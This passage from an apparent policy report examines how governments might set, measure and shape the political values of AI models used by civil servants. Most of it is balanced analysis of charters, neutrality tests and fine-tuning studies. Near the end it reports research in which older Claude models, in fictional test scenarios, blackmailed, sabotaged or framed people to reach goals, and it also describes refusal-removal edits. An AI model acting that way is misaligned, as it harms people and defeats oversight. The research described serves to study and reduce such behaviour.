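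In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw distinguishes open licensing, which lets anyone read and reuse a document, from open governance, in which varied groups help write it and can hold it to account. Both charters are openly licensed but so far have little open governance. The training methods work no matter who writes the charter. Chen's team spent less than $450,000 on computing for the final training run of its large model, after development that cost about $40 million in all. A ruling party with that much money could use its own doctrine in place of the Universal Declaration.

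### A charter that the public wrote

The public had a larger part in an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, voted on possible rules for a chatbot and added their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, from which the organisers drew up 75 principles. A model trained on these principles showed less social bias than a comparison model and did equally well on language and mathematics. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* has since turned the approach into tools that any group can use to write a constitution for an open model.

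No government is known to have run a comparable process for its own officials' assistant, although a city or a single ministry may have done so without much publicity. Redbox, the British tool, collected star ratings from the officials who used it, but the people who received letters or lived under policies drafted with its help had no similar way to comment.

### Who takes part

People who volunteer to write rules for a chatbot have spare time and strong opinions, and they may not be representative of the country's population. Mushkani's pilot shows how much recruitment matters. The word "wheelchair" appeared in 7.6% of the prompts, while "LGBTQ+" and "Indigenous" each appeared in fewer than 1.5%, even though LGBTQ+ organisations took part. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) still considered it unclear how to arrive at a constitution fairly with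 wide public input.

Supporters answer that organisers can choose participants by lot, pay them for their time and publish who took part. They add that a cabinet or a few dozen employees of a software company are even less representative. This comparison is fair when participants only give advice, but less convincing if the decisions of a few hundred people would bind everyone else.

Organised groups could also try to take over the process. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Living constitutions*, using Denmark as their example of a country with its own model. A thousand simulated citizens proposed rules, and a committee of 25 developers and 25 citizens drawn by lot decided on them. The process held up until more than 55% of the citizens were trying to insert harmful rules.

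This result depends on the developers always being honest. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were hostile, a committee with 75% developers still kept out nearly all the harmful rules, while one with 25% usually ended up with only harmful rules. In a ministry, the trusted seats would probably go to officials or suppliers, the people a public process is supposed to check. The committee also had a backlog of 465 items even when every citizen was honest, because it could review only 20 per round.

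Beltoft and colleagues also worry about "participation washing", in which a committee collects the public's views and ignores them. They find this hard to prevent by design and can only urge developers to take contributions seriously.

### When the majority wants a partisan model

A public process could produce partisan rules. If most people dislike the opposition's pension plan, they might vote for a model that calls it reckless. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that the principles chosen in Anthropic's experiment govern the model even for users who disagreed with them.

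One reply is that the public should set general rules but not decide particular answers. People who don't know which party will govern next have a reason to want a model that treats all parties fairly, but a majority that expects to keep winning has less reason to care. A charter therefore also needs a core of rights that no vote can remove, and the people who write it have to agree on that core. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* points out that broad support for AI in the public interest hides a lack of agreement about what this requires.

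Beltoft and colleagues have a more practical way to handle the remaining disagreements. Their constitution marks each rule as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested rule carries a minority version with the same standing as the main one, and the same committee drafts both so that the losing side doesn't get the worse text. People can see from the record if one group keeps ending up in the minority. When a rule is contested, the model could present both positions or pass the question to a human. This would work well for a few important disputes, but a constitution with a hundred contested rules would give an official very little guidance.

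### Whether elections already do this

Finer, who wanted parliament to direct officials in detail, would probably have asked why a country with a parliament needs another assembly to instruct its software. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that questions about the military use of AI belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. It also warns that a very thorough constitution can seem to settle matters that people should still be arguing about. The warning is about Anthropic's document, but a public charter could have the same effect. The Swiss preference for careful steps, for example, would remain in place after an election unless someone amended it.

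Supporters can reply that people elect representatives partly because a whole country cannot meet to discuss every question, and that online tools now make it easier to ask the public directly. Ministers also have a stake in how the model describes their opponents.

These arguments support asking the public, but they don't justify letting the public's answer override a parliament. Parliament could instead commission the charter, vote on it in public and review it once each term. Ministers would then have to follow it as they follow other laws, and voters could remove the members who approved it. The charter would be less independent of politicians than its supporters wanted, but it would have a much better claim to bind people who took no part in writing it.

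### The pension briefing with published instructions

Citizens chosen by lot could draft such a charter, and parliament could approve it. One of its rules might require the model to state who gains and who loses from a proposal before giving the total saving. If the official in the social affairs ministry then asked for two pages on raising the pension age, the model would begin with those effects.

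The draft opens with a short table of gains and losses by age and occupation. Office workers in their thirties gain a little from lower contributions, and builders in their late fifties lose the most. The draft then presents the finance ministry's forecast and the university study, with the reason they differ. After that, it gives the government's case and the opposition's, each in words its supporters would accept.

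The citizens could not agree on how much weight to give the interests of future taxpayers. The charter marks that rule as contested, so the briefing has two short conclusions instead of a recommendation. One is to adopt the higher age, because today's children will otherwise pay more, and the other is to keep the present age, because manual workers can't wait that long. The minister is irritated because he or she had hoped for a single answer.

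A line at the bottom gives the version number of the instructions. The roofer can look up that version to see which groups wrote each rule, when the rule last changed and who objected.

After the opposition wins the election, the same request produces almost the same briefing, with the government's and the opposition's cases swapped. The new minister also wants a single recommendation and asks the digital agency to add one line to the prompt. The agency replies that anyone may propose a change and that the committee will consider this one in about five weeks.

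## Whether political neutrality can be defined and measured

The American order on federal AI requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools", Britain's Civil Service Code requires impartiality, and the Swiss charter requires Apertus to present information neutrally. Supporters of these rules assume that a model can be neutral and that someone could tell if it weren't. A ministry can manage without a perfectly neutral model, but it needs a way to find out whether its model is politically biasing its briefings.

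### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. It argues that no model can fully achieve this, partly for reasons that also apply to people and institutions.

Every point on the political spectrum is a political position, including the middle. A pension age of 66 lies between 65 and 67, but it is still a policy with winners and losers. Silence isn't neutral either, because it tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality also depends on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Nobody can fully verify a model's neutrality, because judging its effects requires knowing what would have happened without it, and its makers' intentions can't be observed directly.

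Language models add technical problems. The people who wrote the training text and the people who rated the answers had political leanings. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so an official who asks once may get a slanted draft even from a model that is balanced on average.

Fisher and colleagues also doubt that full neutrality is always desirable. Neutrality respects people's right to make up their own minds, but some viewpoints may have better evidence than others, and a model that gives them equal space may have to use worse sources for one of them.

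Much of this argument would apply equally to judges and statisticians, yet people can still tell a fair judge from a biased one. Fisher and colleagues accept the point, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They also mention a narrower kind of neutrality that may be achievable, in which principles are justified without assuming that one idea of the good life is superior. A model following that rule could defend a later pension age on grounds of cost, but not by claiming that work ennobles people.

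The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) explains why a model should not be called neutral just because talking to it changes nobody's vote. People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and a model trained to have almost no effect on how they intend to vote might hide crucial information or lie to stop them. A minister who leans towards raising the pension age, for example, should be able to reconsider after reading a briefing.

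### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to get closer to neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a model's overall behaviour, and one to the range of models available. The last column below shows how they apply to officials' work.

| Level | Approximation | What the model or agency does | Use in a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declines to discuss the subject | Only for party work, such as a leaflet |
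| Answer | Avoidance | Gives related information instead of an answer | Poor, since officials need the answer |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable viewpoint | Good for advice before a decision |
| Answer | Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | Good for speeches and parliamentary answers |
| Model | Uniform neutrality | Answers consistently whoever asks and whichever side the subject concerns | Good for letters to citizens and for changes of government |
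| Model | Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own leaning | Bad, since ministers would hear their own views back |
| Model | System transparency | Discloses known leanings and their sources, including the system prompt | Good for auditors and incoming ministers |
| All models | Neutrality through diversity | Lets users choose among models that lean different ways | Useful if the models really do differ |

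Avoiding a question can also be less neutral than it looks. If a civil servant asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies only that the present share is 30%, the civil servant may take this as approval of that figure.

Reasonable pluralism suits the adviser's role best, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable. The philosopher John Rawls, who introduced the idea, deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. Covering every reasonable view also makes answers too long for a two-page briefing.

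A draft speech for a minister shouldn't aim for balance, and labelling it as one-sided is more honest than adding a few token objections. Labels don't remove the slant, though, and Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when the people knew about the bias. They suggest a "political nutrition label" for whole models, which would list economic and social leanings separately and differ by country.

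Tools like Redbox and GenAI.mil could approximate neutrality through diversity, since their users can put the same request to several companies' models. But Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most models leaned liberal. An official who compares three models with the same leaning may take their agreement as confirmation.

### Political questionnaires

One simple way to measure a model's politics is to give it a questionnaire written for voters, such as the Political Compass test, and plot its answers on a chart. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) objects that such tests often rely on multiple-choice questions and cover only a narrow slice of everyday use. A model's answers may also differ from how it drafts. It might agree that people should retire at 65 and still write a fair briefing on retiring at 67, or it might decline to pick an answer but end every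 draft with the opposition's case.

Questionnaires may still be useful as a warning. If a model's answers change sharply when the supplier releases a new version, the ministry has reason to review its briefings again.

### Paired prompts

In a paired-prompt test, the tester takes a request that resembles real work, sends it to the model from two opposed political sides, and compares the answers. The US Department of Energy already instructs contractors, through a contract clause, to use such pairs where feasible.

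The best-documented version of the paired-prompt test is in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that it appeared while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, from persuasive essays to funny stories. A second model grades both answers in each pair on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The other two are whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refuses.

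In Anthropic's November 2025 test, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic ran only some of the models with their makers' system prompts, which it found can appreciably affect the result. By September 2026 Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without any system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). It refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. The gain in even-handedness came from two kinds of request that ministries seldom make, to persuade the user of a position and to write a humorous story with a political point.

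A model can have a high average score and still fail completely on one subject. The test has nine pairs per topic, so if pensions were one of the topics and a model failed all nine, its score would fall by only about 0.7 percentage points. A ministry of social affairs therefore needs a separate score for pensions. The percentage also doesn't measure which side a model favours, so two models with the same score could favour opposite parties.

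Anthropic checked the grading by repeating part of it with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. In a ministry, an official might ask for the case against a reform and get a polite overview of the debate instead.

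The test also covers mostly American politics, and it grades only the first answer to a short prompt. If an official asks for five revisions of a draft, the final version may have a slant that wasn't in the first.

OpenAI's evaluation varies the tone of the request as well as its politics. Each of its 100 topics has five questions, which are neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mild questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity the most. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models.

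OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the share would probably be higher in a ministry that works on contested reforms. The evaluation leaves out answers that use web search because choosing sources is a separate problem, which may be the larger one for a ministry whose model answers by searching a collection of documents.

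### A pair of pension requests

Suppose a tester asks each of two models to write two briefings, one arguing for raising the pension age to 67 and the other for keeping it at 65. A grader scores each briefing from 0 to 10. The numbers are invented.

| Measure | Model A, raise | Model A, keep | Model B, raise | Model B, keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness | 9 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Depth | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
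| Caveats | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |

Model B writes a full case for the reform but a thin case against it, with far more caveats. The gaps between its two drafts are 3, 4 and 5 points, or 4 on average, while Model A's average gap is about 0.7. If the score is ten minus the average gap, Model A gets 9.3 and Model B gets 6.

Now suppose the pension fund will run short within eight years at either age unless contributions rise, and both main parties have promised not to raise them. Neither side likes to mention the shortfall, so it rarely appears in the speeches and articles from which Model A learned to argue each case, and both of its drafts leave it out. Model A still scores 9.3, because the tester compared the drafts only with each other. If Model A had mentioned the shortfall in one draft, the minister would have learned something important, but the model's score for even-handedness might have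 fallen.

Comparing both drafts with an independent checklist can reveal omissions they share. Before the test, pension specialists could list the ten facts that any competent briefing should contain. If both of Model A's drafts include the same seven, the gap between them is zero but the coverage is only 70%, and the list shows which three are missing. This takes more work than using paired prompts alone, because someone has to write and update a list for every subject.

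### What readers perceive

Another approach is to ask people whether an answer looks slanted. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as leaning left. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's. xAI's models ranked second, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output.

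That result seems to conflict with the 96% that xAI's Grok 4 scored in Anthropic's test some months later. The versions may have differed, but both results could also be right, because a model can argue equally well for either side when told which to take and still lean left when asked an open question. Officials make both kinds of request, so a ministry would want both tests.

When Hall and his colleagues told the models to be neutral, raters found the answers less biased, better and more trustworthy. This is encouraging, but the neutral answers used more words like "balance" and "complex", and raters may partly have rewarded that tone. Raters can also notice an omission only if they already know about the thing left out. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an argument for abolishing the death penalty that didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Most Americans have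 heard of those considerations and could notice their absence, but few could have spotted that a forecast for a pension fund was missing.

Hall acknowledges that people can see a wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as biased. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat often.

### Positions at the United Nations

Political scientists have long estimated governments' foreign-policy positions from their votes in the UN General Assembly. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) applied the same methods to four models. Each model read the text of 5,555 resolutions the Assembly had adopted with some disagreement since 1946, and chose whether to support each one, oppose it or abstain. Chupilkin instructed the models to judge the substance and not to assume they represented any country.

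The simpler of the two measures is raw agreement. Support counts as 1, abstention as 0 and opposition as −1. For a model and a country with N votes in common, the score is

S = 1 − (sum of squared differences between their votes) / 4N

The measure scores a pair of votes as 1 if they are identical, 0.75 if one is an abstention and the other is a yes or a no, and 0 if one is a yes and the other is a no. Its weakness is that any two voters who usually vote yes will score as similar.

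The other measure estimates an "ideal point", a position on a single line that is usually read as closeness to the liberal international order led by the United States. The chance that a country or model supports a resolution depends on its position multiplied by a weight for that resolution. The weight is large for votes that divide countries along the line and close to zero for other votes, which therefore have little effect on the estimate. One unit on the line is one standard deviation across all the countries and models.

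| Model | Home country | Supported, all resolutions | Supported, where the US opposed but China and Russia supported | Nearest permanent Security Council member, 2001–2025 | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek | China | 37.8% | 36.1% | France | 1.5 |

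All three American models are at least two standard deviations from the US government. DeepSeek's model is closest to France, and by raw agreement since 2001 it matches China less than it matches any other permanent member of the UN Security Council.

The American models' answers don't necessarily reflect Russia's reasons. Resolutions tend to combine nearly universal aims with treaties, money and legal claims that governments dispute. All four models supported a 2020 text on the right to food, which the Assembly adopted by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. They also supported a 2024 resolution against an arms race in space. Fifty countries opposed that resolution, whose preamble welcomes a draft treaty from China and Russia. A model that judges the text may approve of the peaceful aim, while a diplomat also considers who gains from the treaty.

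The study is limited by its use of one English prompt and one answer per resolution. Every resolution had also passed, so a model that tends to agree will look like the countries that usually vote yes. Chupilkin also points out that a model could be close to Russia on the overall scale and far from it on Ukraine. By raw agreement since 2001, the three American models are closest to China rather than Russia, and still furthest from the United States.

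Even so, the results make it hard to infer a model's politics from its owner's nationality. Developers train on text from many countries and then reward helpful, well-meaning answers, and neither step necessarily reproduces a government's strategy. Nationality can still matter a great deal on subjects that a government polices. Colville and colleagues found guided answers even in modified versions of DeepSeek, although the DeepSeek model in the UN study supported only 38% of the resolutions, while China supported 85%. A foreign ministry that buys a domestic model for its politics should therefore test it on the subjects the ministry handles. A match may not be desirable, though, because a model that disagrees with the government may be a better source of independent analysis.

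### Where equal treatment would mislead

The pension debate involves facts, values and forecasts. It is a fact that people in most countries live longer than they did in 1990. Whether it is fair to make a builder work until 67 is a question of values. The date when the fund will run short is a forecast. Competent economists may disagree about it, but some estimates are much better than others.

Paired prompts work well for the question about the builder but badly for the fact, because a model that argues equally well that lives are getting longer and that they are getting shorter has written at least one misleading answer. Fisher and colleagues call this problem "both-sidesism". A tester should keep paired prompts for choices between policies, check facts against an answer key, and judge forecasts by whether the draft gives a range and explains the main assumption. Slant ratings need the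 same care, since Hall suspects that people may perceive bias in an answer simply because it states facts flatly.

It is difficult to decide which questions should have a correct answer. Fisher and colleagues gave several models from 2024 and early 2025 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought the models should answer directly. GPT-4o did so 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 69% of the time. Whether Claude's responses were too cautious depends on whether human rights are considered settled, which is a value judgement even though most governments have endorsed the declaration.

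A government that controls the answer key used to test its model can declare that its reform has worked and mark every doubt as an error. China's filing standard leaves room for this because it ties accuracy partly to "mainstream perception". In a democracy, it would be safer to have the national statistics office or an independent budget office write the key than the ministry whose policy the model describes.

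### Many parties, or no opposition

Most of these tests compare two sides. A parliament with seven parties has 21 possible pairs of parties, so a test the size of Anthropic's would grow from 1,350 prompt pairs to 28,350. Testers would need fewer prompts if they asked for the best case for each party's position and compared the weakest answer with the average. They could reduce the number further by grouping parties that agree on the subject, since seven parties rarely have seven different policies on a subject such as pensions. A small party may get a weaker case because the training data included little about it, but a minister from that party would still receive worse service.

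OpenAI reports early signs that the five faults it tests for are much the same across regions, and a grader can look for a personal opinion or an unjustified refusal in any country. But the questions need local authors, because a charged question about the American border doesn't test how a model handles Belgian pensions. Slant ratings also work in countries with many parties if the survey includes enough supporters of the small ones.

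In countries with no lawful opposition, an official can't safely ask a model to make the opposition's case, and raters may not say what they think. A questionnaire could still measure how closely a model follows the party line, but not whether it is fair. The method based on UN General Assembly votes is the easiest to apply in these countries, because one-party states and monarchies vote there too, but it covers only foreign policy.

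Paired prompts could still work in such a country if the tester chose pairs that the leadership permits. One pair might compare raising the retirement age quickly with raising it slowly. Another might ask for evidence that a county's pension scheme is succeeding, then for evidence that it is failing. A model that wrote two pages on the scheme's success and a paragraph on its failure would be a poor source of information about policies that aren't working.

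## How far prompts and fine-tuning change a model's values

Whether ministers, a ruling party or a citizens' assembly choose the model's values, they assume that the model will act on values written into a prompt or a set of training examples. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this works well on the subjects the prompt or examples cover but much less predictably on others.

### How far a system prompt moves a model

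In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models a 70-item political questionnaire. In most runs the system prompt described one of twelve political characters, such as a moderate libertarian or a hardline authoritarian, in 70 to 250 words, while other runs had no character, for comparison. Across 63,700 answers, the prompt explained about 88% of the variation on economic questions and 93% on social ones, and the choice of model explained less than 3% of either.

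Those percentages are partly a result of the study's design, because the characters were meant to differ widely. An earlier study that Bućan and colleagues cite kept the character fixed and changed the questionnaire's wording instead. In that study, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation.

The size of the shift is more informative. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the hardline authoritarian prompt lowered the average score from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models crossed the midpoint. The length of the prompt doesn't explain the shift. In a check on DeepSeek's model, a long prompt without political content moved the answers by about 4 points, compared with 38 for the most extreme characters.

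DeepSeek's model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite moved least, by 24 and 26 points on average, while Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 moved by 33. The models differed more when a prompt combined an economic position with a view of state authority. With those prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek and Gemini covered 13–15% of the political chart, while the other four covered 31–39%. An outside test can't show whether a model moves little because its developer trained it to be consistent or because it blocks certain answers.

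All seven models also tended to come closer to the requested position when it was left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional, than when it combined left-wing with traditional views or right-wing with progressive ones. A government that wants both generous pensions and traditional family policy might therefore get a model that follows only half of its prompt. One right-wing authoritarian prompt moved every model to the traditional side on social questions, even though it didn't mention tradition. The questionnaire may have caused some of the effect, since its own items may link the two subjects.

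Stronger wording doesn't always shift a model's answers further either. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on economics when the prompt described a revolutionary than when it described a less extreme left-winger.

The models only had to choose among five labels, so they might follow the same prompts less closely when drafting a briefing. Model size probably matters too. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning helped small models such as Phi-2 express distinct ideologies, and adding explicit prompts afterwards made little difference.

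### Training a model towards an official line

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer in line with China's official positions on sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. They started from a Chinese-language version of Llama 3, an open model from the American company Meta, and called the result VC-LLM, for "value-consistent".

The training had three stages. The model first learned from 33.7 gigabytes of official news, government websites, policies, meeting records and books. It then learned from questions and answers, some taken directly from foreign ministry spokespeople's remarks. For the last stage, one model wrote provocative questions about sensitive subjects, a larger model answered them in line with the official position, and a third discarded answers that were evasive, incomplete or inconsistent with that position. This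 produced 64,238 more examples.

Another model then scored answers to 174 questions on how well they fit "mainstream" Chinese values. An answer that fully took China's side got 5 points, a neutral one got 3, a contrary or false one got 1, and a failure to answer got 0.

| Model | Average in Chinese | Average in English |
|---|---|---|
| A related Chinese version of Llama 3 | 2.75 | 2.36 |
| VC-LLM without the last stage | 3.72 | 2.06 |
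| VC-LLM | 4.80 | 4.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as released | 4.21 | 3.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the last stage only | 4.86 | 4.87 |
| GPT-4o | 2.86 | 2.10 |

The official documents seem to have had little effect in English, where VC-LLM scored only 2.06 before the last stage. A government that works in two languages would need to train and test its model in both. Most governments could use this method, since about 64,000 machine-written examples were enough to move a small Qwen model almost to the top of the scale. They could probably also use it to teach a model a civil-service code or a public charter.

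A Qwen model graded the answers and another wrote the training answers, so part of the gain may come from a shared style. But the grader gave the same score as human annotators about 87% of the time.

More seriously, the scale doesn't separate loyalty from truth. An accurate answer that contradicts the official position can get 1 point, the same as an invented one.

### Removing a line that someone else put in

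A government outside China that wants to use a Chinese open model may need to reduce its refusals to answer political questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how independent groups changed DeepSeek-R1, which refuses many such questions. Some fine-tuned it on factual answers to those questions, and others removed the parts of the model most closely associated with censorship. Both approaches reduced refusals and largely preserved the model's abilities. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a way to remove or introduce political refusals in a Chinese open model without retraining it.

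Related models from one company can also differ greatly. DeepSeek-V3 contributed to R1's training, but *R1dacted* (2025) found that it censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 censors. A ministry therefore has to test the exact version it plans to use.

Refusals are easier to remove than the political positions behind them, as Colville and colleagues found with DeepSeek. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested "abliterated" versions of two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Bolt, from the American chipmaker NVIDIA. Abliterated models have been edited to remove the internal pattern that produces refusals. Each model judged 16 pairs of opposed statements about Taiwan's status. A score of −1 means the model always sided with Beijing, and +1 means it always sided with Taiwan's constitution and government.

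Ko asked the questions in English and in Chinese, using both the Traditional characters of Taiwan and the Simplified characters of mainland China. The two Chinese versions had the same wording because software converted only the characters.

| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
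| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, edited, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

The original Qwen refused to answer 23 of the 27 times it was asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the edited one never refused. But the edited model still agreed in all three scripts that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. It also sometimes used the Chinese authorities' term for the events of 1989, "political turmoil", as if it were the ordinary name. Counting only refusals would therefore overstate how well the edit worked.

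Bolt's scores are harder to attribute to Chinese censorship, because NVIDIA, an American company, released it. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 in Simplified characters and 0.06 in Traditional ones. Ko also examined 740,000 web documents and found that text about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often. This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that public training data includes state media content. But NVIDIA also trained Bolt on data that Chinese developers' models had generated, so the cause is uncertain.

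Four sentences in a system prompt nearly eliminated the lean in the edited Qwen. They said that the model was assisting a user in Taiwan, that Taiwan was a sovereign state, and that the model could explain Beijing's claims but not present them as fact. The prompt didn't mention 1989, but the model's scores on 1989 also rose, from +0.52 to +0.90 in Traditional Chinese. This is an easy test, because the prompt contains most of the answers. Ko expects a prompt asserting the opposite to work equally well. The lean remains in the weights, so it would return if somebody deleted the four sentences.

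Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, chose a scale on which his own country's constitutional position counts as +1. Someone in Beijing would choose a different scale, but the gap between the two scripts would be the same size.

### When training spreads too far

Fine-tuning on one subject can change a model's answers on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were dry and factually defensible, mentioned no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening of training data. The right-trained model then moved to the right on subjects outside economics, such as criminal justice and the environment, by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-trained model moved to the left on such subjects by an average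 of 0.17.

More ordinary data had a similar effect. Graham and colleagues trained one model on 50 pieces of workplace guidance on topics such as hiring and performance reviews. The guidance tended to attribute individual problems to systemic causes. The model moved left by 0.15, about 90% as far as the model trained on left-leaning economics. A ministry's file of past briefings could easily look just as harmless, and might also shift a model trained on it.

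Some answers became extreme. When asked about a controversial writer on race and intelligence, one right-trained model attributed most of the gap in test scores between Black and white people to genes, a claim the original model had dismissed. When asked for the best case for violent revolution, a left-trained model argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. Officials would rarely ask such leading questions, but the answers show that the training affected more than economics.

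Graham and colleagues then put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt instead. This produced most of the shift on economics but much less of it on other subjects. That narrower effect is an advantage for a ministry that only wants to change how its model writes about pensions.

The strength of the spread varies. In Gemma 3, a smaller open model from Google, the average shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing the economics examples with an equal amount of general training data also helped limit the spread. The right-trained model then differed significantly from the original on only two of ten other subjects, though the left-trained one still differed on all ten.

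The direction of the change can also be hard to predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes training one copy of a Qwen model to prefer "coastal" American sports teams and another to prefer "southern" ones. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative, but both models' political answers changed in much the same way.

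How models store political positions may partly explain this. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies parts of four models that affect their stance on many topics, and other parts that mainly affect a single topic. Training a model on pensions could alter both kinds of parts.

### Accuracy and candour

Political training did little damage to arithmetic in the models that Graham and colleagues trained on economics, which scored within one percentage point of the original on a standard set of school maths problems. There seems to be little evidence on whether political training makes a model write worse code. More is known about the reverse effect, since earlier researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated tasks.

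Fine-tuning may weaken a model's candour more easily than its maths. Graham and colleagues also trained a model on food-safety advice that was accurate but written in the style of a wellness magazine. They then gave it messages from users with dangerous delusions and scored how firmly it disagreed, from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. The model still did well at maths, so an ordinary test of ability would not have shown the change.

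A ministry might want to fine-tune a model on its most reassuring letters to the public. If tone carries over in the same way, the model could become less willing to tell a minister that a forecast is wrong. Nobody has shown this for ministries' letters, but a ministry could test for it quite cheaply by putting errors into an official's request and comparing how often the model points them out before and after the training.

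### When training doesn't spread far enough

Developers also have trouble getting the values they want a model to have to carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known fault in older Claude models. In fictional situations, the models sometimes resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime to achieve a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

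Training the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, was just as effective and also improved behaviour on a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

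Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pre-training where its later training has gaps. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name, perhaps because the model then drew more on stories about other AIs than on its training as Claude. Governments often rename the models they buy, so they may want to repeat their safety tests under the new name.

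These experiments concerned blackmail rather than politics, but a ministry's training examples could fail in a similar way. A model trained on a hundred balanced briefings on pensions may learn to balance briefings on pensions and little else. Explaining in each example why the opposing evidence is included might help the model write balanced briefings on housing or defence too.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic has this problem even though it has far more experience of such training than any ministry.

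The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. A ministry that fine-tuned models from two suppliers on the same examples might also end up with models whose values differ.

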